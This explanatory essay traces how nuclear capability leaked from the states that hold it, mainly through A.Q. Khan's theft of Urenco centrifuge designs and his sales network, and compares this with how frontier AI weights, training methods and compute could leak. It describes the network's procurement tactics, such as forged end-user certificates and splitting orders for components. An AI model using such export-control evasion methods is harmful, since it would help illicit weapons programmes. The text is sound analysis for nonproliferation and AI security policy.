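# How nuclear capability has leaked from the states that hold it, and whether frontier AI could leak the same way

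## What nuclear states and AI developers hold that could leak

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons, or the means to make them, to states and groups that did not have them before. Some countries did most of the work themselves, while others benefited from leakage. A capability leaks when it passes from a state that holds it to someone whom that state's declared policy excludes, through theft, sale or a transfer that officials tolerate. This history bears on artificial intelligence because a few developers hold the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, and some researchers expect those systems to become dangerous enough to need similar restraint. In both fields, the question is whether a dangerous capability held by a few will stay with them.

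### Nine states and their stocks

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, estimates that these states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, roughly 130 more than a year earlier, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. Russia and the United States own almost 86% of the total.

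A state has to guard its fissile material as well as its warheads. This material is either highly enriched uranium (HEU) or separated plutonium, and no one can make a nuclear weapon without it. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), put the world total at about 1,240 tonnes of HEU and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the beginning of 2025. The table gives the warhead counts beside the national stocks that IPFM researchers estimated for Kristensen and Korda's chapter.

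| State | First test | Warheads, January 2026 | HEU, tonnes | Separated plutonium, tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1949 | 5,420 | 680 | 193 |
| United States | 1945 | 5,042 | 476 | 87.8 |
| China | 1964 | 620 | 14 | 3 |
| France | 1960 | 370 | 29 | 105 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 225 | 23 | 120 |
| India | 1974 | 190 | 6 | 12 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 170 | 6 | 0.62 |
| Israel | no date given | 90 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
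| North Korea | 2006 | 60 | uncertain | 0.04 |

States without nuclear weapons own most of the remainder, mainly Japan, which has 44.4 tonnes of plutonium. Much of the British and French plutonium is also civilian and comes from reprocessing spent reactor fuel.

International inspectors see only a fraction of all this. According to IPFM, roughly 8 tonnes of HEU are under international safeguards, the system of inspections and measurements meant to detect diversion to weapons. So are 165 tonnes of plutonium, though that figure includes some under bilateral monitoring. The security of the rest depends on its owners' guards and bookkeeping. The number of owners has fallen, however. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) counted 22 countries with at least a kilogram of HEU or separated plutonium, and 32 countries plus Taiwan that had removed all their HEU.

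### Why material is the main obstacle

Besides material, three things can leak. Equipment includes the machines that produce fissile material and their specialised parts. Designs are the drawings and specifications for both weapons and the machines. Skilled people carry tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and from working beside experienced colleagues, and which documents do not convey.

Nuclear material, designs and expertise leak in different ways. If someone takes a kilogram of plutonium from a vault, a careful inventory will show the loss. Someone can copy a drawing and leave the original in its drawer, so nothing is missing. An engineer can resign openly and take away knowledge that the employer cannot recover.

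Material is the hardest of the four to obtain because it does not occur naturally in a usable form. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which does not. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, usually with gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the two isotopes by their slight difference in mass. One centrifuge does very little enrichment, so a plant links thousands of them. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to at most 5% uranium-235. Uranium counts as highly enriched at 20%, and weapon-grade uranium is usually above 90%.

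Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90% is done by the time it reaches 5%. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235 and 993 are uranium-238. Reaching 5% uranium-235 means removing about 860 of the uranium-238 atoms. Going from 5% to 20% means removing about 105 more, and going from 20% to 90% only about 27 more. These counts ignore losses, but the proportions are about right. Civilian enrichment worries nonproliferation officials because a plant that makes ordinary reactor fuel has already done most of the work of making weapons-grade uranium.

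A weapons programme also does not need a large plant. Engineers measure enrichment capacity in separative work units. Kristensen and Korda's chapter gives 30,000 to 45,000 units a year for Pakistan's military plant at Kahuta and 5.1 million for the commercial plant at Almelo in the Netherlands, so Kahuta has less than 1% of Almelo's capacity. Kahuta's technology came from the European enterprise behind the Almelo plant, through the Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan.

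Plutonium forms in reactor fuel when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and a reprocessing plant then has to separate it chemically from intensely radioactive waste. Producing either plutonium or HEU therefore requires industrial facilities. The National Academies concluded that non-state groups cannot build and run such facilities, and that acquiring enough HEU is the most difficult step towards an improvised bomb. They added that a group that obtained HEU already made might be able to muster the expertise for a crude device.

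Estimates from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which runs most of the world's safeguards, show the same imbalance. Turning HEU or plutonium metal into finished metal components would take about 7 to 10 days, while starting from low-enriched uranium would take 3 to 12 months. Both figures assume that the facilities exist, the processes work and the non-nuclear parts are ready, so they don't indicate how long a beginner would take. They do show how much of the remaining delay is avoided by starting with the right material.

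Inspectors also need to know how much missing material should alarm them. The IAEA uses a "significant quantity" of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 contained in HEU, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. It defines this as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, uses that definition to correct people who, as often happens, take the figures for the minimum needed for a bomb. The figures allow for processing losses and serve to set inspection goals. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kilograms for plutonium. Moore points out that if the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money.

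These amounts are tiny compared with the world's stocks. The 570 tonnes of separated plutonium come to about 71,000 significant quantities. IPFM researchers estimate that Russia has 672 tonnes of HEU in weapons or available for them, give or take 120 tonnes. If that material is about 90% enriched, the margin of error alone is more than 4,000 significant quantities. Russia's own records may be much better, but no outsider could notice the theft of one significant quantity from such a total.

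### Early leaks

Nuclear secrets began leaking before the first bomb was finished. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, arrived with the British delegation in 1944 at Los Alamos, the secret American weapons laboratory in New Mexico (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). He was a cleared scientist who passed on what his clearance let him see, and he had volunteered his services to the Soviet embassy in London by 1942, according to Smithsonian Magazine. A decrypted Soviet message from 1944 did not lead the FBI to him until weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. He signed a confession the following January. Until 1995 the public knew of only two Soviet spies at the laboratory, Fuchs and David Greenglass. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019) identified another, Oscar Seborer, some 75 years after he spied. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The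 fourth atomic spy* (2021) lists these three and Theodore Hall as the four wartime spies. Some people have called Seborer the most damaging of them, but the laboratory says its own documents suggest otherwise. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates that Western sources saved the Soviet programme about two years. That figure is rough, and modest for secrets of this quality; Soviet industry still had to produce the plutonium.

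Governments have also handed the capability over on purpose. In the early 1980s, by Khan's own account and that of US officials, China gave Pakistan a weapon design and enough HEU for about two bombs, while Chinese leaders said in public that they helped no other country to build nuclear weapons. China has denied giving such help. If the accounts are right, China chose to leak the capability, and locks and guards would not have prevented it. Open sharing between allies is different. Britain, for example, draws its submarine-launched missiles from a pool it shares with the United States, as American policy provides. Other cases are harder to classify. The fissile-material appendix to Kristensen and Korda's chapter notes that Israel may have illicitly acquired about 300 kilograms of weapon-grade HEU, around eleven significant quantities, from the United States in or before 1965, though this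 remains unconfirmed sixty years later.

### What an AI developer holds

A frontier AI developer holds its model weights, algorithmic insights, and compute, and it controls who may use the models it runs. None of these alone is equivalent to a nuclear state's vault.

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. The research organisation RAND (2024) called them the culmination of everything that goes into training, and cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two models from 2023. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief who takes the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The closest nuclear counterpart is fissile material, which also takes expensive industrial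 work to produce that a thief does not have to repeat. But weights, unlike plutonium, can be copied, as a drawing can. They are a computer file, terabytes in size, so the owner still has the original after a theft and the thief can make as many copies as storage allows.

Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper to train and run. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), includes model architectures, training recipes, methods of refining a model after its main training, and ways to run it more efficiently. It cites evidence that between 2012 and 2023 such improvements halved the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. These insights correspond to both designs and skilled people in the nuclear case, because some are in code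 and documents and others are only in researchers' heads. Stolen weights give a thief immediate use of one model, whereas a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. But the method is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, much as a bomb design is of little use without HEU. It may also lose its value quickly, while a warhead design stays useful for decades. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks.

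Compute means the chips and computing time needed to train or run models. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) liken AI chips to fissile material. They want governments to know where high-end chips are and to stop smugglers from supplying terrorists and small pariah states. Like fissile material, chips are physical objects that officials can count and track. But centrifuges are arguably a better match, because chips are the machinery that turns a raw input, data, into the dangerous product, and training a model does not use them up. Even so, a state can switch off its centrifuges once it has the HEU, while the owner of a model needs chips for as long as the model runs.

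Access to running models can also leak capability. Most customers never receive the weights. They send requests over the internet through an application programming interface (API), and the developer's computers return the answers. The developer can watch for misuse, refuse a request or close the account. This arrangement resembles the American nuclear bombs stationed at allied air bases in Europe, which give the allies some of the benefit while staying in US custody. But a customer can still collect a model's answers and train another model on them, a practice called distillation. The nuclear precedent is India, which made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

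How much a leak would matter depends on where the danger from AI would come from, which is disputed. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that a powerful technology changes the world only as people and organisations adopt it, which is slow and leaves time to adapt. If they are right, one more holder of a frontier model makes little difference in itself. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that a single group could use a capable system to engineer a pathogen or attack a power grid, which would not require wide adoption. Nuclear weapons are a precedent for this view, since they are dangerous even though only nine states own them. But if a few holders are enough to create the danger, it matters a good deal who they are, and adoption figures would not reveal a stolen copy. A leak could give an excluded group a frontier model long before ordinary adoption would, provided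 the group has the chips and staff to use it.

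## How A.Q. Khan stole centrifuge technology and sold it

Abdul Qadeer Khan was responsible for the largest nuclear leak on record, first from the Netherlands and its partners and then from Pakistan. In 1975 he took European centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, and he spent the next decade buying the parts to build the machines. He then used many of the same suppliers to sell centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and he also sold Libya a bomb design.

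### The theft from Urenco

Khan studied in West Berlin and Delft before earning a doctorate in metallurgical engineering at Leuven, in Belgium. In May 1972 he joined FDO, a Dutch engineering laboratory. FDO worked for the Dutch partner in Urenco, the consortium that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had founded to enrich uranium for their power reactors. Khan's task was to strengthen the metal parts of centrifuges so that the machines could spin faster. *The A. Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007), a study for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, found no evidence that Pakistan had planted him at FDO. His thesis supervisor had recommended him because he had the right skills.

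Within a week of starting, Khan was visiting Urenco's plant at Almelo. He had no clearance for the plant, but his employers agreed to the visits, and nobody inside stopped him from entering more sensitive areas. FDO had obtained a limited security clearance for him partly on the ground that his wife was Dutch, though she was a South African with a British passport. In late 1974 Urenco's Dutch partner needed someone to translate documents on two German centrifuges, the G-1 and the more advanced G-2. According to *A.Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005), Khan got the job and had unsupervised access to the papers for 16 days.

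By then Khan had already offered his services to Pakistan, in a letter to its prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, in September 1974, four months after India tested a nuclear device. He was told that Pakistan would need him, but that he should stay in the Netherlands for a while and learn more. In August 1975 Pakistani officials began ordering parts from Urenco's own suppliers. A colleague, the photographer Frits Veerman, says he warned his superiors that year after Khan asked him for pictures of centrifuges. In October FDO moved Khan off enrichment work after he asked suspicious questions at a trade fair in Switzerland. On 15 December he left for Pakistan, supposedly on holiday, and later resigned by letter. He took with him copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies.

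Accounts differ on which designs he took. Breivik and Toft mention a Dutch machine as well as the two German ones. *Project Butter Factory* (Slijper 2007) argues that Pakistan probably also benefited from the 4-M, a secret experimental model that Khan had researched. The list of suppliers may have been as useful as any drawing, because Pakistan had little industry capable of making the parts.

Dutch intelligence began watching Khan soon after he joined FDO, but nobody stopped him. According to Expatica's *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go* (2005), the former prime minister Ruud Lubbers said on Dutch radio that the CIA had twice asked the Dutch not to detain Khan, in 1975 and in 1986, because it wanted to learn more about his activities. Lubbers was economics minister in 1975, so he was well placed to know. But he was speaking thirty years later, and his account is convenient for the Dutch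 authorities, who had failures to explain.

Urenco blamed FDO for Khan's access, FDO blamed the Dutch security authorities, and the authorities blamed Urenco. In early 1977 the Dutch security service considered investigating Henk Slebos, a friend of Khan's who worked for another Urenco subcontractor, but decided against it. Britain, a partner in Urenco, learned of the breach late, and Hansard (1980) records the MP Tam Dalyell asking Margaret Thatcher why the Dutch had taken four years to report it. She replied that a confidential Dutch inquiry had examined how far Dutch officials understood the breach's significance. When the Dutch government published a version of that inquiry in 1980, it told parliament that investigators could not prove beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken or passed on secrets.

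In 1983, a Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison. He appealed, and in 1985 an appeals court overturned the conviction because he had never properly received the summons. Prosecutors did not bring the case again, and Khan kept visiting the Netherlands.

### Buying an enrichment plant in pieces

In July 1976 Bhutto put Khan in charge of uranium enrichment. Khan got his own laboratory, later named Khan Research Laboratories (KRL), and the job of building a plant at Kahuta. Much of the work consisted of buying parts. Most Western countries controlled the export of complete centrifuges and their major parts, but not of the simpler components. Many of these were dual-use goods, which have both industrial and nuclear uses.

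Two Dutch companies, for example, sold Pakistan thousands of unfinished tubes for centrifuge rotors, the parts that spin. The tubes were made of maraging steel, a very strong alloy. Breivik and Toft give the number as 6,200, while *The Khan Affair* (1980), a cable from the US Embassy in The Hague, gives 6,500. Dutch officials asked the companies not to deliver the tubes but had no specific ban to invoke, and the companies went ahead.

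The buyers changed their methods as governments tightened export rules. *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks* (Fitzpatrick, 2007) describes 15 of these methods, drawing on a dossier that Fitzpatrick edited for the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS). Pakistan's embassies placed orders and sent goods home in diplomatic bags. Procurement agents often paid up to 50% above the market price. When exporting countries restricted whole units, Pakistan bought components, unfinished pieces that the rules might not cover, and machines to make parts at home. Two or three agents might try to buy the same item, so that one refusal did not end the search. Agents also hid a critical component in a long list of useless goods.

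Many sales depended on a false end-user certificate, the document in which a buyer declares who will use the goods. Fitzpatrick describes a South African case in which two members of the network took an innocent local company's old order forms and changed the equipment listed on them, so that a German supplier believed it was selling flow meters to that company. The goods went through South Africa and Dubai to Pakistan's centrifuge plants, and each country's customs officers saw one ordinary-looking leg of the journey.

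Much of Khan's supply network relied on personal loyalty. Slebos had known Khan since 1963, when both studied metallurgy at Delft. The subcontractor dismissed Slebos in 1976 after Urenco complained that he kept turning up in places where he had no business, and he soon became one of Khan's main suppliers. His former boss, Nico Zondag, told Slijper that Slebos once invited him to Pakistan while carrying a suitcase of drawings of centrifuge parts. Zondag warned the security staff of Urenco's Dutch partner, who, as he remembers it, asked why he didn't go along and grab the suitcase. Dutch authorities caught Slebos over an illegal export in 1983, but in the 1990s his firms were still making about one shipment a week to Pakistan.

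Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978, but the Kahuta plant was not fully operational until 1984. Its centrifuges kept breaking down, partly because Khan's team was in a hurry. The team also had technical problems that it could not buy solutions to, because drawings and parts did not give it the tacit knowledge it needed.

Papers published by the National Security Archive, a research group that obtains declassified documents, indicate that American officials were also slow, learning only in 1978 how quickly Pakistan was moving towards a centrifuge plant. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 and, with Britain, pressed other governments to stop sales to the programme. Officials in the Carter administration recognised that export controls could not disrupt Pakistan's purchases enough. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear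 Program* reports that their successors under Ronald Reagan still thought controls could delay the programme. By then the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan, and Congress waived the sanctions because the United States needed Pakistan to pass aid to the Afghan resistance.

### From buyer to seller

In the mid-1980s Khan began ordering about twice as many components as Pakistan needed. Western intelligence agencies noticed the orders but assumed they were all for the domestic programme. Pakistan was also replacing its first centrifuge, the aluminium-rotor P-1, with the P-2, whose maraging-steel rotor could spin about twice as fast. Khan therefore had surplus machines to sell, as well as suppliers who wanted more business. From 1987 his laboratory published technical papers containing details that Western governments kept secret. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications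 for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) suggests that these papers may also have served as advertising.

Iran was the first major customer. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005) describes a handwritten one-page offer that Iran said came from a foreign intermediary in 1987. The offer included a disassembled sample centrifuge with drawings, plans for a complete plant, materials for 2,000 centrifuges, workshop equipment, and the means to turn enriched uranium into metal and cast it. Laufer reports prices for the package ranging from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Iran told inspectors it took only drawings and parts of one or two centrifuges from the network, and bought some of the other items elsewhere. It also had a 15-page document on turning uranium into metal and casting it as hemispheres, which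 have an obvious use in a weapon. Iran said the network had supplied this document without being asked.

The next Iranian deal began in 1993. Iran said that the network had approached it, which the IAEA could not confirm. Khan's organiser in Dubai, the Sri Lankan businessman Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, later told Malaysian police that he had arranged for two containers of used centrifuges to go from Pakistan to Iran for about $3 million. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2007), Libya had originally ordered most of the goods in this deal. Many were in poor condition. Iran met the intermediaries up to ten times between 1996 and 1999 to complain about quality and ask technical questions. At a meeting in Dubai in 1996, the network compensated Iran for the poor goods with a full set of general drawings for the P-2, a better centrifuge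 design.

The evidence on North Korea is much thinner. KRL worked with North Korea on missiles from the early 1990s, and Khan visited at least 13 times. *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, puts the transfer at about two dozen centrifuges and some measuring equipment, around 2000. Many analysts suspect that Pakistan paid for North Korean missiles with centrifuge technology. Pervez Musharraf, the general who ruled Pakistan when the network was exposed, insisted that his country had paid in money. North Korea denied buying any enrichment technology.

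### The order from Libya

Libya placed by far the largest order, after a hesitant start. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) dates the first contact to January 1984, when Khan offered centrifuge technology to a senior Libyan official, who judged it too demanding for the country. Talks between 1989 and 1991 led to an agreement, and Libya received drawings and some components but no complete machines. Libyan officials thought they had overpaid. The United Nations imposed an embargo on Libya in 1992, and much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai, so the network had Libyan goods to sell to Iran.

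Libya returned to Khan in 1995. Two years later it received 20 assembled P-1 centrifuges and parts for another 200. In September 2000 it received two sample P-2 machines, then ordered 5,000 and later raised the order to 10,000. Each P-2 has roughly 100 different components, so the order came to about a million parts. A plant of that size could have produced enough HEU for about ten weapons a year. Libya also discussed buying 20 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges take in as a gas, and received about 2 tonnes. The Bush administration put the whole deal at $100 million, but George Tenet, then head of the CIA, recalled that the Libyans told American officials they had thought the price was $200 million.

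Pakistan could not supply 10,000 machines from its surplus, so the network arranged to have them made elsewhere. The table follows the division of labour that Albright and Hinderstein describe in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* and adds details from other investigations.

| Place | Part in the Libyan order |
|---|---|
| Pakistan | The first centrifuges, the P-2 samples and the designs |
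| Dubai | Front companies, payments, repackaging and onward shipment |
| Malaysia | Fixed aluminium parts, about 15% of all components, from the SCOPE factory |
| Turkey | Motors, power supplies and ring magnets |
| South Africa | Equipment to feed gas into the centrifuges and withdraw it |
| Switzerland | Engineers and middlemen, including one who oversaw production at SCOPE |
| Spain and Italy | Machine tools for a workshop where Libya could make its own parts |

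Most people in this chain did not need to know what they were making. SCOPE signed a $13 million contract with Tahir in December 2001 for 25,000 aluminium components, and its representatives said they believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry in Dubai. In South Africa, the owner of the engineering firm Tradefin admitted that he did know. His firm tried to make the maraging-steel rotors and failed. Libya never received any rotors under this order, so it could not assemble a complete P-2 from the parts it had.

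In late 2001 or early 2002 the network also gave Libya documents for a nuclear weapon. Albright and Hinderstein identify the design as a Chinese warhead of about 500 kilograms, tested on a missile in 1966. This supports accounts that China had given Pakistan a weapon design. The drawings covered about 95% of the weapon, and Libya would have had to develop the missing parts itself or go back to the seller. Libyan officials reportedly handed the papers to inspectors in two shopping bags from a Pakistani clothing shop.

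Inspectors could seal Libya's papers, but this did not undo the leak. The IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive information, including weapon design information, existed in electronic form. Inspectors had no way to count the copies on other people's computers. Some members of the network also had more recent documents on making HEU components and testing weapon parts.

### Offers that found no buyer

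Several governments turned Khan down. In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, an intermediary acting for Khan offered Iraqi intelligence a bomb design and help with enrichment. Materials would come from Europe through a company in Dubai. UN inspectors found the Iraqi memo about the meeting in 1995. Iraq's weapons scientists had feared a sting and asked for a sample, which they said never came. Khan and the Pakistani government denied making the offer.

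Egypt apparently declined as well. Pakistani investigators reportedly concluded that talks with Syria had also ended without a sale, though a witness at a US congressional hearing in 2006 claimed that the CIA had revealed one. Libya itself had refused in 1984. As far as the evidence goes, the would-be buyers refused because they doubted the seller or their own ability to use the goods, and export controls had little to do with their decisions.

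### Seizure, confession and trials

According to Albright and Hinderstein, American intelligence had partly penetrated the network by 2000. By 2003 Western agencies had informants inside it. Early that year the British and American governments decided to shut it down, and they targeted the fourth shipment that the SCOPE factory had sent towards Libya.

The German-owned ship *BBC China* picked up the cargo in Dubai and passed through the Suez Canal. On 4 October 2003 it made an unscheduled stop at Taranto, in southern Italy, where the authorities gave the captain the numbers of five containers to unload. According to Laufer, the containers held parts for about 1,000 centrifuges. The searchers missed another container, which the Libyans themselves reported when it reached Libya the following March.

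The seizure was secret at first, and American and British officials used it in talks they were already holding with Muammar Gaddafi's government. With it, they could show Gaddafi how much they knew without exposing their informants. On 19 December Libya announced it was giving up its weapons programme, and its records and equipment then revealed the rest of the network. Inspectors were also tracing Iran's centrifuges to Pakistan.

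Musharraf's government was reluctant to arrest Khan, a national hero. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, recalled telling Musharraf that Washington would make the case public within weeks and that he should deal with Khan first. On 4 February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television and took sole responsibility. Musharraf pardoned him almost at once but kept him under house arrest. Khan later retracted the confession and regained his freedom in 2009 (Dawn, *US lobbied to stop Pakistan nuclear drive*). He died in 2021.

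His partners were not punished much more severely. By early 2007 prosecutors in eight countries had charged about fifteen people, and Breivik and Toft found that the sentences ranged from fines to a little over seven years in prison. The longest went to Rainer Vollmerich, a German middleman who had falsified end-user documents for goods sent to Pakistan. Fitzpatrick noted in 2007 that only a few of the roughly 40 people whom investigators had publicly linked to Khan were in prison. Malaysia detained Tahir in 2004 without making any charges public, and later released him. Pakistan questioned between 11 and 25 KRL employees and prosecuted none.

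Slebos openly admitted to supplying Pakistan's programme for almost thirty years, but his case shows how hard it was to get convictions and how light the penalties could be. In 2005 a Dutch court found him guilty of five illegal exports, of goods as ordinary as graphite, pressure gauges and O-rings, and sentenced him to a year in prison, eight months of it suspended. It acquitted him over 10,000 unfinished centrifuge bearings, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Slebos Bottom Bearing Preforms* (2006), although these had a much clearer nuclear purpose. In January 2009 an appeal court raised the sentence to 18 months, six of them suspended, with €135,000 in fines, according to Stop Wapenhandel's *Press release Dr. A.Q. Khan Case*.

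Governments also withheld evidence from one another. German prosecutors asked four countries for help with one trial and got no answer. Swiss authorities got no information from the United States when they asked about Friedrich Tinner and his two sons, Swiss engineers whom Tahir had named as suppliers. Breivik and Toft suspect that some states were protecting their intelligence sources.

### What Pakistan's government and army knew

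Pakistan has maintained that Khan acted alone and for money. Some evidence supports this. He had an almost unlimited budget at KRL and access to cargo planes, and customs did not inspect his shipments, so he could send goods abroad without asking permission each time. He became far richer than his salary could explain. After American officials complained about dealings with North Korea in 2000, Pakistani investigators found large sums in the private accounts of several KRL scientists. Musharraf removed Khan from the laboratory in March 2001 and later said that suspicions of proliferation were a critical reason. Much of the work on the Libyan order took place after his removal and outside Pakistan.

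The army guarded the nuclear programme, yet hardware left Pakistan over many years. Musharraf argued that Khan had mostly passed on knowledge, which he said was impossible to detect, but that does not explain the containers of centrifuges. Military personnel from Khan Research Laboratories (KRL) also travelled with Khan to North Korea.

The most direct testimony concerns General Mirza Aslam Beg, the army chief from 1988 to 1991. Henry Rowen, then a Pentagon official, said Beg told him in 1990 that Pakistan would share nuclear technology with Iran if American support fell short. Robert Oakley, a former US ambassador, said Beg described an understanding with Iran in 1991, under which Pakistan would give nuclear help in return for oil and conventional weapons. Beg called Rowen's account a lie. He later admitted that Khan had told him about a transfer of used centrifuges, but said Khan had assured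 him they were too outdated to help Iran much in the short run. Benazir Bhutto, prime minister for part of this period, said she had forbidden nuclear exports and that the army must have known. Beg had refused her access to KRL.

All these witnesses had reputations to protect, and Khan contradicted himself. At different times he blamed people close to Bhutto, said army officers had approved the transfers, and claimed sole responsibility. Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him in person. They could submit written questions, and Pakistani officials relayed what they said were his answers.

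Fitzpatrick treats state involvement as a matter of degree, which fits the evidence better than a single verdict. The state authorised and paid for the purchases for Pakistan's own programme, while the sales to Libya were almost entirely private business. Iran and North Korea fall somewhere between. Who gained from each deal helps show how far the state was involved. Libya's payments went to Khan and his partners, and the more serious charge against the state in that case is negligence. North Korea's missiles went to the Pakistani armed forces, and Albright and Hinderstein consider North Korea the customer whose purchases the government most likely knew of or approved. In Iran's case, Beg's admission implies that the army's commander at least tolerated a transfer.

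### Watching the network instead of closing it

Western governments had known about Khan for almost thirty years before they acted against him. The argument for waiting was that an arrest would remove one man and warn the rest of his network, while surveillance could reveal his suppliers and customers. This worked better in some periods than in others.

Watching Khan instead of arresting him worked badly in the 1970s. If Lubbers is right, the CIA let Khan go in 1975 to follow him. But Washington did not grasp how fast Pakistan's centrifuge project was moving until 1978, the year Pakistan first enriched uranium. The agencies then missed Khan's shift from buying to selling in the mid-1980s, although they could see the extra orders. Arresting him in 1975 might not have stopped Pakistan, whose officials were already contacting suppliers, but it would have deprived them of the person who best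 understood the drawings. Instead of arresting him, the Dutch could also have warned the companies on Urenco's supplier list, although this would have alerted Khan.

The United States had another motive besides gathering intelligence, because in the 1980s it wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. In the 1990s American officials suspected sales to Iran and North Korea. Pakistan denied everything when they raised the matter, and the officials were unwilling or unable to produce enough evidence to change its position.

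The waiting between 2000 and 2003 is easier to defend. Informants led the agencies to a cargo that nobody could explain away, which helped bring about Libya's disclosures and Khan's arrest. An earlier seizure, made with incomplete information, might have left most of the workshops running. But during these years the network delivered the weapon documents to Libya, along with three earlier shipments from SCOPE. The agencies may not have known about the documents in time. The damage stayed small because Libya chose to surrender everything, which no one could have counted on in 2001.

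### Resolution 1540 and the Proliferation Security Initiative

The Khan network had exploited countries with weak export laws. Malaysian police concluded after the SCOPE affair that their country had no obligation to inquire into exports of nuclear equipment. In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which for the first time required every state to adopt and enforce export controls. Until then the main suppliers had coordinated their controls through the voluntary Nuclear Suppliers Group. Fitzpatrick welcomed the resolution but regretted that it set no common standard, so a government could pass a weak law and claim to have complied.

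Under the Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States launched in May 2003, participating governments agree to use their existing legal powers to stop and search suspicious cargoes already in transit. The *BBC China* operation is the obvious model, but it is doubtful evidence for the initiative because it depended on informants whom the agencies had recruited for a separate purpose, some of them probably before the initiative existed.

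There is little evidence that either measure worked. Three years after the resolution, Fitzpatrick found that many countries still had no laws on nuclear-related trade, even more had not put controls into practice, and only a handful investigated thoroughly and punished offenders. According to a European intelligence report described in RUSI's *The nuclear black market*, Pakistan itself had bought more since early 2004 than it needed for spare parts.

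On the other hand, nobody has discovered another network like Khan's. The 2023 RUSI commentary notes this, but adds that Iran and North Korea went on to buy what they needed through their own agents, using methods Khan had used in the 1970s and 1980s. The controls may have discouraged imitators, or few people may ever have been in a position to imitate him, since he had a state's centrifuge programme at his disposal, surplus machines and almost no supervision. One case in half a century is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

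The same commentary names North Korea as a possible successor. North Korea has exported nuclear technology before, including a reactor for Syria that Israel bombed in 2007 while it was under construction. A sale of that kind would probably need approval from the country's leaders, so North Korean export laws would not prevent it. Other governments would have to find and intercept the cargo.

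## What the buyers built with what Khan sold them

Iran, Libya and North Korea all bought centrifuge technology based on the same stolen European designs, with very different results. Libya ordered the most but enriched no uranium. Iran bought less and struggled for more than a decade, but then enriched uranium by the tonne. North Korea seems to have received the least hardware, yet in 2010 it showed American visitors a hall full of centrifuges. These cases are the closest we have to a test of how much a leaked package helps its buyer. The evidence is uneven, though, because inspectors had free access in Libya, partial access in Iran and almost none in North Korea.

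### Libya

Libya began trying to make centrifuges in the early 1980s, before it bought anything from Khan. A foreign expert helped its technicians until 1992, but in about ten years they did not get a single machine to work.

The 20 assembled P-1 centrifuges that arrived in 1997 should have been a much better start. According to the IAEA, Libya took until October 2000 to test one machine successfully. It then began installing cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, of 9, 19 and 64 machines. In April 2002, before any of the cascades was complete, Libya moved the equipment for security reasons. It said it had never put uranium into any of the machines.

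Libya had enough uranium. It had imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate from Niger between 1978 and 1981, and the network supplied some of the gas that centrifuges need. But Libya had trouble with other purchases too. In 1986 it bought a uranium-processing plant in ready-made modules from a Japanese company, but it assembled only part of the plant and never ran it.

Libya said the weapon documents also went unused. The IAEA found no sign of weapons work and concluded that Libya could not design or manufacture the components.

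### Iran

Iran turned to the black market in the mid-1980s, after its open attempts to buy nuclear plants had mostly failed. It told the IAEA that it received drawings and a few centrifuge parts in 1987, assigned three researchers to the project for six years, and did not ask the network for technical help. Inspectors called this account "not inconsistent" with their findings, the IAEA's phrase for a statement it cannot confirm but has no credible reason to reject.

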